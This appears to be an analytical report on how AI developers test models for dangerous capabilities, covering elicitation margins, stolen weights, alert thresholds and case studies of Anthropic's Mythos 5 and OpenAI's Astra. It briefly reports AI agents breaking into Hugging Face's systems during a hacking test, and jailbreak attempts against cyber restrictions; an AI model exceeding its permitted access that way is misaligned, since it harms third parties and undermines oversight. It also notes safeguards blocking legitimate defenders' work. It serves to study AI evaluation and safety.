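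Large gains may also be more common than the exponential distribution implies. Suppose the chance of gaining more than *g* points is 1/(1 + *g*/5)², which also gives a mean of 5. One untried method then has a 21% chance of closing a 6-point gap, instead of 30%. But the gap needed to keep the total chance at 5% rises to 26.4 points for two methods and 64.9 for ten. With ten untried methods, no score would be low enough to clear a model, so the developer would have to test more of the methods first.

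### Whose effort sets the standard

Testers only need to try methods that likely attackers could use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers judge how much effort is enough by what relevant attackers could realistically achieve, given their resources and available alternatives. An amateur might rely on free tools and published jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), while a government could hire specialists and train the model on secret data.

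Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for threats from unsophisticated attackers. Their most demanding standard is state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes further training and a thorough search for the best prompts and tools. They suggest that testers follow public rankings of AI agents to learn which enhancements work.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of enhancement. But there is always another way to improve a model's performance, so the paper finds "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". It considers requiring testers to put in more effort than an attacker would, after adjusting for the quality of the work, but judges this likely to be too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves the question open.

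This objection has some force, because staff who spend another month on elicitation can't spend it on safeguards. But testers who only match the effort of one attacker do too little, because attackers share what they find. Suppose each attacker has a 1% chance of discovering a method that gets the model past the cutoff. If 100 attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. Once somebody publishes the method, any amateur can use it. Testers should therefore compare their effort with the combined effort of all likely attackers over the whole period until the next test.

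A government with unpublished methods may be able to get more out of a model than even state-of-the-art elicitation does. Barnett and Thiergart point out that outsiders can't establish how capable the strongest states are, because the information is classified. They add that such a state may have little reason to put much effort into a model that is no better than its own experts, since it could pursue its goals without the model. That argument doesn't hold if the model makes attacks much cheaper or allows far more of them.

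### Stolen and published weights

Attackers have fewer methods if they can reach a model only through the developer's service. The developer can decide whether to let customers train the model further, limit how much they use it, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for help with attacks. Someone who has the weights can train the model on any data, run it for as long as they can pay for computers, and keep every attempt private.

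Suppose attackers could use four of the ten untried methods through the service, and all ten if they had the weights. A developer that offers only the service then needs a gap of 21.8 points, while one that publishes the weights needs 26.4. If the service-only developer's model has a gap of 22 points, its chance of false clearance is 4.8% while the weights stay secret and 11.6% if someone steals them. A 10% chance of theft raises the overall chance of false clearance to 5.5%, which is above the limit.

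When somebody finds a new method, the developer of a monitored service can also add filters or withdraw the model within days, whereas copies of published weights remain in use. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an openly released model may need more foresight about future risks. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, adjusts elicitation to the access attackers will have, for example by further training models whose weights OpenAI will release.

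A developer that leaves certain elicitation methods out of its tests because its service blocks them is relying on a safeguard. It can no longer argue only that the model lacks the ability, and it also needs evidence that the restrictions work and that thieves can't get the weights.

### When to stop

A common rule is to stop eliciting when further work brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers use a separate set of practice tasks to revise their prompts, tools and training until returns diminish and they see no more spurious failures, meaning failures that don't reflect the model's ability. Ideally, testers would continue as long as any known approach would predictably bring a large gain.

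To find spurious failures, testers have to read the failed attempts. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes faults that are easy to fix, limits that some attackers might overcome, and fundamental limits on what the model can do. Suppose the model's 56 failures on the network tasks include 8 caused by broken tools, 14 that a skilled attacker might have avoided, and 34 in which the model didn't understand the network. Fixing the tools alone could raise the score from 44% to 52%, so the developer has to fix them and rerun those tasks before it can clear the model.

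This rule can fail because gains can level off for the methods in use while a different method would still add a lot. If five prompt changes in a row add less than a point, testers could reasonably stop changing prompts, but they still wouldn't know whether giving the model a debugger would raise the score.

Statistical stopping rules have the same limitation. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that stops repeating a test once the score estimate is precise enough or has stopped getting more precise. In nine trials, the software would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned runs, and its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average. It is slower to stop when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success. None of the nine trials had a score that low, but Pilditch tested this feature separately.

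Testers can use the software to estimate that a model solves 44% of the tasks with the current prompts and tools, give or take a few points, but not to estimate how many it would solve with others. The software helps coverage mainly because it frees up runs that testers can use to try new methods.

A developer could instead fix the effort in advance, as with the three weeks of elicitation in the earlier test plan. But three weeks may be far more than a model scoring 5% needs, and too little for one scoring 44%. Testers could also spend all three weeks on small changes to prompts and never try further training. Setting a minimum effort for each method would prevent this, and the developer could raise the minimum as the model's score gets closer to the cutoff.

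A second team can also test the model independently. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many methods both teams missed. If one team finds 8 methods that raise the score, the other finds 6, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6/4, or 12. Together the teams have found 10, so they have missed an estimated 2. By the earlier calculation, the gap would then have to be at least 18.4 points.

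This estimate is too low if both teams read the same papers and use the same software, because they will find the same methods and miss the same ones. The second team should therefore have different expertise and not see the first team's work until it has finished its own. An outside team will still miss a great deal if the developer gives it only a few days or a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The estimate also leaves out methods that nobody could have found yet.

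### What developers say about their own effort

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies on how well their policies show that their elicitation methods are comprehensive. OpenAI received 90% for describing several strategies in detail, while five companies received zero. Anthropic and Microsoft each received 75% because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods but gave no quantities.

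The scores are based on companies' written policies rather than their actual testing, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Companies scored lower on a related question, whether they explain how later enhancements to a model affect their assessment of its capabilities. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or below.

Recent system cards give more detail about individual tests, such as how refusals affected Astra's scores and how much time and text Mythos 5.1 could use to design RNA. To judge coverage, a reader would also need to know which methods the testers tried, how long they spent on each, and how much each one added, including those that added nothing. Outsiders could then suggest missing methods and estimate how large the next gain might be.

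A developer can also admit that its testing is incomplete, as OpenAI did when it could not yet rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before release, but tightened security without waiting for the results. Gaps in coverage therefore did not count in the model's favour.

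### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A developer that clears a model does need some kind of upper bound, because it claims that the model's ability is below the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper bound. If their argument applied without exception, it would undermine every inability argument.

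Another concern is that some models can learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails every step of an attack might look safe, but an attacker who supplied the right manual could help it complete all of them. Testers can't easily predict which missing skills a model would pick up this way.

A defender of inability arguments can reply that a release decision requires only a limited bound on what the model can do. A developer might claim that nobody with less than $100,000 to spend, using any method likely to be public within six months, could get the model to solve half of the network tasks. Critics could dispute this claim by naming a method the testers left out or showing that criminals have larger budgets. The claim would be false if someone published a method in the fourth month that took the model past 50% within that budget.

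Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of bound in principle for misuse, but not one based on current evaluations. Their objection is much stronger for a model that might pursue its own aims, because such a model could use abilities that no human has managed to elicit. A limit on attackers' money or skill therefore wouldn't bound what it could do.

Kaur's formula also supports a limited bound on the odds that a model is dangerous. In the example with rates of 90% and 10%, three independent failures divide those odds by 729. But three runs by the same team with the same tools aren't independent. Someone also has to justify the 90% rate, and tests on locked models can justify it only for abilities that a colleague has hidden.

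*Safety Cases* (2024) describes GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but says it is hard to rule out that later software could make an AI system dangerous. Developers must therefore show a large margin between a system's capabilities and dangerous ones. The paper also predicts that inability arguments will weaken as AI advances, because a system that can automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

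The required margin depends mostly on how often a new method produces a very large gain. Suppose a model scores 10%, the gap is 40 points, and ten methods are untried. The chance that at least one of them closes the gap is 0.3% under the exponential distribution and 12% under the distribution with more frequent large gains. Someone can reasonably treat the test as an upper bound against the stated attackers if they believe the first figure, but not if they believe the second. Developers' records of past gains are too short to show which distribution is closer to the truth.

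## Allowing for capability growth after the test

A sound bound on what attackers can do with a model must still hold until the next round of tests. Before then, people may find better ways to use the released model, and the developer may train a more capable one, so the margin has to cover both kinds of growth. Once other people have a model's weights, the developer can't stop them from improving it, though it can still stop training new models.

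### Better use of a released model

If new tools and techniques raised the score of the model in the network example by one point a month, it would go from 44% to the cutoff of 50% in six months. A developer should allow four points for this growth if it offers the model only through its own service, retests it every three months and needs another month to add safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't add safeguards to the copies later, so the allowance has to cover the whole time that attackers might use the model. Over two years, that would be 24 points.

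Assuming two years of steady gains may be too pessimistic, because techniques can reach their limits and attackers may switch to newer models. Davidson and colleagues suspected that some gains, such as the one from submitting a model's most common answer, might happen only once, but they expected gains from tools and agent software to continue. They didn't know whether the techniques' combined gains had a ceiling. Without an estimate of that ceiling, a developer can't say how large an allowance a published model needs.

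Such improvements can cost very little. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and some of the enhancements they surveyed needed less than 0.01% as much compute as the original training. For GPT-4, that would be under $5,000. A government that monitored only large training runs would not notice work on this scale.

Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer needs a smaller buffer if it monitors its service and can block risky enhancements. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would stop offering a released model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if the tests had underestimated the model and it could reach the next threshold. In an emergency, Anthropic would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

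### The early safety buffers

The first frameworks used effective compute to measure growth between tests. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. A developer that uses three times as much compute, with methods three times as efficient, increases effective compute ninefold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures of capability, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

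Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. As a safety buffer, Anthropic aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the capability level that worried it.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 1 unit. A model just below 1 unit passes, and training continues. By the next test it has almost 4 units and the test triggers, but its effective compute could still grow by half before it became dangerous. With a fourfold buffer, the model could have reached the dangerous level by the day of that test. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could safely continue during the evaluation.

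The remaining factor of 1.5 would not cover much improvement after release, since most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved models by more than a fivefold increase in compute would. But Anthropic also made allowances beyond the buffer. It counted a model as having reached the next level if the model could get there with further training, tools and prompts costing less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues note that it also counted an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

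In the first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It wanted the tests to flag any model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round. It called for an adequate safety buffer but gave no figure.

### What replaced them

| Policy | Growth in effective compute that requires a new test | Time between rounds | Allowance for further growth |
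|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | sixfold buffer |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months | buffer of unstated size |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months | informal estimate |
| METR's draft policy | 4 times | 6 months | argument that the next increase in scale is safe |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | none | 3 to 6 months, for Risk Reports | no figure |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024 because frequent deadlines left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. This is reasonable if the extra time leads to better elicitation, since a poor test every three months may miss more than a good one every six. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. Instead, it asked its staff for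 informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results.

Uncertainty about how large the buffer should be is a weak reason not to set a figure. If a developer can't tell whether it needs a fourfold or a tenfold buffer, the cautious choice is tenfold. An informal estimate could also lead to tenfold, but outsiders can't check the estimate unless the developer publishes it.

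Under its current policy, which doesn't tie testing to compute, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that analyses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

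A fixed calendar interval between tests allows more growth when progress speeds up. In an example in Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year at the ordinary pace and 81-fold at twice that pace. At the ordinary pace, it triples in six months, so a six-month rule is stricter than the old fourfold rule. At the faster pace, it grows ninefold in six months, more than the entire old buffer. The fourfold rule would have required a new test in less than four months at that pace. The separate analyses may fill this gap, but Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

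METR's draft policy would require a developer to argue, before each large increase in scale, that the next model would stay below every threshold whose safeguards were not ready. The argument would have to draw on test results and the relationship between compute and performance, and a third party would have to approve it. For new models, this rule is better than the six-month retest because it applies before the developer creates a dangerous model. The retest would still be needed to catch better ways of using existing models.

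Few companies had firm rules on any of this in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for specifying how often they test. Anthropic scored 100%, as the only company to set both a time interval and a compute interval, but its rewritten policy no longer includes the compute interval. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

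The companies also scored low on later enhancements because of similar gaps, although Microsoft had promised to retest models at least every six months to assess progress in fine-tuning and tools. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of elicitation. A company that tracks none of this could start with a wide enough margin and not notice when later capability growth has used it up.

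### Placing an alert threshold

An alert threshold is a score below the cutoff that triggers closer testing or preparation of safeguards. Anthropic adopted something similar in October 2024, when it turned its old autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further evaluation and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically require those safeguards. Google uses alert thresholds too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks in 2025.

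The right place for the alert depends on how fast ability grows and how long the developer takes to respond. Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold. The developer learns nothing more until the next test, and after that test it still has to install safeguards. Let *t* be the total of these two periods in months. If ability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) over that time. For ability to reach the capability threshold only when the safeguards are ready, the developer needs

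alert threshold = capability threshold / 2^(*t*/*D*).

Suppose the capability threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours at a 50% success rate. The developer tests every three months and needs three months to install safeguards, so *t* is 6 months. If *D* is 7 months, the alert should be set at 40/2^(6/7), or about 22 hours; if *D* is 4 months, it should be set at 40/2^(6/4), or about 14 hours.

METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates are closer to four months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the time horizon at an 80% success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found an even shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March reduced some recent models'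 time horizons by up to 20%. The table shows where the alert would fall for each doubling time.

| Test interval plus installation time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 27 hours | 20 hours | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 22 hours | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| 9 months | 16 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 months | 12 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |

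If the developer relied on an outdated trend, it would have too little time to prepare its safeguards. It might set the alert at 22 hours because it expected the time horizon to double every seven months. If the time horizon actually doubled every four months, it could go from just below the alert to the threshold within three and a half months. The safeguards would then arrive two and a half months late, when the time horizon had reached about 62 hours.

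The developer can also shorten *t*. Under METR's draft policy, a developer must stop training more capable models if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security is adequate. With tests every three months, new models could gain capability for only about four months before training would have to stop. At a doubling time of four months, the alert could then move from 14 hours to 20. But this works only if the developer keeps its promise to stop. The installation time is also hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of planned safety work, but GovAI points out that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments.

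The best-known measurements of time horizon may not be precise enough for these alerts. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That model would have passed an alert at 14 hours, but nobody could tell from the result whether it had passed the alert at 22 hours or the threshold at 40. Under METR's standard rule, the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes both alerts and ends at the threshold.

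A developer in this position could build longer tasks or put the alert where the measurements are still reliable. An alert at 16 hours would give the developer 5.3 months before ability reached 40 hours if ability doubles every four months, and 3.9 months if it doubles every 89 days. Both are too short if testing and installation take six months.

The formula assumes that the measured value is correct. If better elicitation would have multiplied the time horizon by 1.5, the alert has to fall from 14 hours to about 9. Percentage scores can't keep doubling, so for tests that use them the developer can subtract expected growth instead. If successive models gain two points a month on the network tasks and *t* is six months, the alert belongs at 50 − 12, or 38%. The model that scored 44% is already above that level, so the developer should be preparing safeguards for its successor even if the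 current model can be cleared.

Setting an alert too low is a less serious mistake than setting the cutoff too low, because reaching the alert leads to more work but does not restrict the product. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research, where its current threshold is very high. These earlier thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards first.

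### Jumps in ability

All of these calculations assume that ability grows smoothly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes only that there will be no large jumps in general ability as long as compute and research effort increase gradually. It doesn't assume any limit on how fast ability grows over time. If AI systems automate research, a year's progress might take only weeks. Google DeepMind plans to prepare safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. Unless those forecasts account for the possible acceleration, the safeguards could be late even without a sudden jump.

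Dangerous abilities can also appear suddenly while the skills behind them improve gradually. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the model must complete all of them, with the same independent chance of success at each.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

A developer that tested only whole attacks would see almost no successes at first, then a rise from 1% to 36% after the success rate on each step rose by 15 percentage points. An alert based on individual steps would give much earlier warning. It would not help if a model suddenly gained one missing skill, such as recovering from its own mistakes, that made the other steps possible.

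New tools can cause a jump in capability without any new training, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow test. A developer could allow for this by dividing the alert level by the largest jump it thinks plausible, but the result may be too low to help it decide when to act. If one technique might triple a model's time horizon, the 14-hour alert would become 4.7 hours, which leading models passed some time ago, so the alert would always be on. More frequent testing is a better response to jumps in new models. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes an early practice of testing models during training if they reached four times the compute of the last model tested, and retesting the company's most capable model every three months.

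Tests during training can underestimate a model's abilities, because the model has not yet had all the fine-tuning that would reveal them. Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning before these tests and relied on the buffer to cover the rest. If a model passed the next threshold during training before anyone noticed, Anthropic planned to lock down access to the weights immediately and have its executives meet to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to delete.

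## Deciding when a model comes close to a threshold

A developer that has separately estimated random error, missed capability and later growth needs to combine them into one figure to compare with the gap. It can't just add the estimates, because some errors partly cancel and others overlap.

### Adding up the margin

Independent random errors in the score and the cutoff partly cancel, because the two are unlikely to both be badly off in the direction that makes the model look safe. The earlier calculation therefore added the squares of their standard errors and took the square root. With standard errors of 4.3 points for the score and 3 for the cutoff, the combined error is 5.2 points, well below their sum of 7.3.

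Under-elicitation has no such offset. If testers know that poor tools lowered the model's score by six points, they have to add all six before they allow for chance.

Suppose the developer ran 100 tasks, left two elicitation methods untried, and accepts a 5% chance of error from each source. By the earlier calculation, the untried methods need an allowance of 18.4 points, so the model passes if

score + 1.645 × standard error + 18.4 < 50.

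At a score of 24%, the left side is 24 + 7.0 + 18.4, or 49.4, and at 25% it is just over 50. The highest passing score is therefore 24%, and the model that scored 44% is far above it. Allowing for a standard error of 3 points in the cutoff lowers the highest passing score only to 23%.

This sum is somewhat cautious, because a model is unlikely both to have had very bad luck on the test and to gain a great deal from an untried method. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error from the two sources together, the highest passing score is about 29%.

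Subtracting the four points of growth expected before the next test is run and safeguards are in place would lower the limit from 24% to 20%. But the developer may already have counted that growth. If it comes from outsiders discovering the two methods that the testers skipped, the 18.4 points already cover it. An allowance based on the best scores anyone later got from earlier models also covers gains from later tools. The developer should allow for growth only from improvements that its other allowances leave out.

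### The choices at a small gap

A developer whose model falls inside the margin has five main choices.

| Choice | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Test further | Staff time, computing and some delay | The developer |
| Treat the threshold as crossed | Safeguards, and refusals of harmless requests | The developer and legitimate users |
| Release with limits | Lost sales, and no access for most people who would use the model well | The developer and the excluded users |
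| Delay the release | Lost revenue and later benefits | The developer and its customers |
| Release as below the threshold | The chance of a false clearance | Mostly the public |

These downsides can be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its strongest models takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Customers also go without a better model while a company delays it. In simulations described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model completed computer tasks in about 47% less time than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

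Further testing is worth doing only if it has a reasonable chance of changing the decision. Suppose the testers tried both remaining methods on the model that scored 44% and ran 400 tasks to reduce random error. They could clear the model only if neither method added more than about two points, and with the gains assumed earlier, the chance of that is about one in ten. A model that scored 30% would have about an 80% chance of passing after the same two methods, even with only 100 tasks. The developer should keep testing the model that scored 30% and start work on safeguards for the one that scored 44%.

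A developer can also combine the choices, for example by applying safeguards immediately and removing them if further tests show they aren't needed. This suits cases where wrongly clearing a model would be hard to reverse.

### Precautions and clearances in 2025 and early 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the kind of help that requires them. It had not concluded that they were required. Its tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and questions about virology.

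Anthropic cleared a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 critique from AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, objects that Anthropic mostly didn't explain what its cutoffs meant or which tests it based the decision on. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that is weak evidence of safety if nobody knows how far above the threshold Opus 4 might be.

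Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google judged it below the Critical Capability Level. Google also cleared the model in biology, saying it did not consistently or completely help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. The published evidence was the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added experts' scores from other sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

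Multiple-choice questions leave out most practical work, so those results don't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon. They also can't support a claim that the model is below the threshold. To support that claim, Google would have needed to explain why a model that matches experts on these tests is still below the threshold, or publish more of the expert testing it mentioned.

OpenAI took a more cautious approach to similar evidence. In spring 2025, it said its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it had not established that the system met the definition.

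Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when OpenAI took the precaution of treating its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The pace of progress made this reasonable. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, scores on hacking-competition challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A developer that tests every three months would need a margin of 49 points to allow for another rise of that size. OpenAI instead began planning as though each new model could reach High.

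### Claude Mythos 5 and a narrow clearance

It was also becoming harder for Anthropic to rule out that its models had crossed its next thresholds. In November 2025, it found that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed neither the weapons threshold nor the automated research threshold, but it qualified the finding. The weapons threshold was very high. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the model, describes that threshold partly as raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release of that model under ASL-3 safeguards in early 2026, but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might misjudge Opus 5.

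Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, is the clearest case of a model judged to be only just below a threshold. Anthropic now calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, which covers both models, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged it to be below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

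The clearance depends heavily on the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold earlier focused on models that could help moderately resourced teams backed by experts. By the end of May 2026, it required that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems much closer to the old description than to the new one, so we can infer little from the clearance about whether Mythos 5 was dangerous in the sense the old wording suggested.

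Anthropic's decision about safeguards was easier to defend than its finding. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, the company introduced protections in response to both thresholds, so some of the relevant safeguards were already in place if Mythos 5 was above CB-2 after all. Readers can't calculate how far the model was from CB-2, because CB-2 has no cutoff.

The same problem remained with Mythos 5.1 in September. According to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's case rested on tests run by people, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. These failures are relevant, and experts can notice weaknesses that an automatic score would miss. But the graders' standards may change between releases, and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

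Anthropic reached the same two conclusions for Claude Opus 5 in July, placing it above CB-1 and below CB-2. In September, it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, and released it with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. For other risks, Anthropic relied partly on comparisons with earlier models. It found that Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk (risk from the model's own aims or behaviour), and cited as support that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Comparison saves a lot of testing, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. If each new model can be slightly stronger than the last and still count as comparable, several small steps could also add up to a large increase that nobody tested directly.

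### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, after internal tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in programming and hacking. It announced this the next day. The company was already under pressure over security. In a July incident that did not involve Astra, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test.

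Immediately after the announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, monitored all of the model's work with tools, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also told the White House it planned to delay the release. OpenAI acted on a result that was still uncertain, because waiting for a firm finding would have left the model less protected for another three and a half weeks.

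On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, and notes that the framework required a pause at the Critical level. But the Hugging Face breach also prompted the pause, so the pause isn't good evidence that a threshold alone can make a company stop training. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

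OpenAI had not changed the definition of Critical in the meantime. A model meets it if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many strongly defended critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a novel attack on strongly defended targets given only a general instruction.

OpenAI published these comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had classed as High.

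| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks with several stages | 59% | 27% |
| SRE-Bench, working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench, attacks on software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

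OpenAI gave no cutoff for any of these scores, so none of them could settle the question. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. On one task, it failed with the flaw it was given and then succeeded with another it remembered. OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

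The strongest evidence came from attempts on a real browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the work but could not offer ideas or steer the model, Astra. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

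Irregular, which ran the first two tests in the table, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't cancel OpenAI's finding, because a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. OpenAI may also have drawn out more of the model's ability by letting it use up to 64 copies of itself at once. Irregular had only seven challenges at its highest level of difficulty, and seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% if the challenges are independent.

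People could disagree about whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. A company that wanted to avoid the classification could have argued that they don't, or waited until its model solved Irregular's hardest challenges. OpenAI read its threshold cautiously, even though this meant more work and a later release.

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September but limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Selected testers got those first, and a programme for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes new monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions for customers who let it use tools. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, but it had set no public minimum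 for such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% is enough.

This protection also hinders defenders, who demonstrate that software flaws can be exploited in order to decide which to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledges that the limits would block some legitimate security work. They affect a small hospital without approved access more than a large security company that has it.

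### Where Astra stayed below a threshold

OpenAI also used Astra's tests to conclude that it had not reached Critical capability in biology or High capability in self-improvement. One of the biology results was fairly close to the cutoff. The model had to predict how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, compared with a provisional cutoff of 0.600. With 1,100 variants, the standard error is only about 0.02, so bad luck in the choice of variants is unlikely to explain the gap, though better elicitation could still close it.

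OpenAI's conclusion is more convincing than it would be from that test alone, because Astra fell far short on the other three. On one, predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, it scored 0.45 against a cutoff of 0.75. However, all four tests measure prediction from laboratory data, so they could all fail to detect the danger if an attacker mainly needed the model to come up with ideas.

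In the self-improvement category, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, or 78%. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High, but its discussion of the result doesn't state the cutoff. With only 41 bugs, the upper bound on Astra's score is about 87%. If the cutoff is 85%, random error alone makes it unclear whether Astra is below it.

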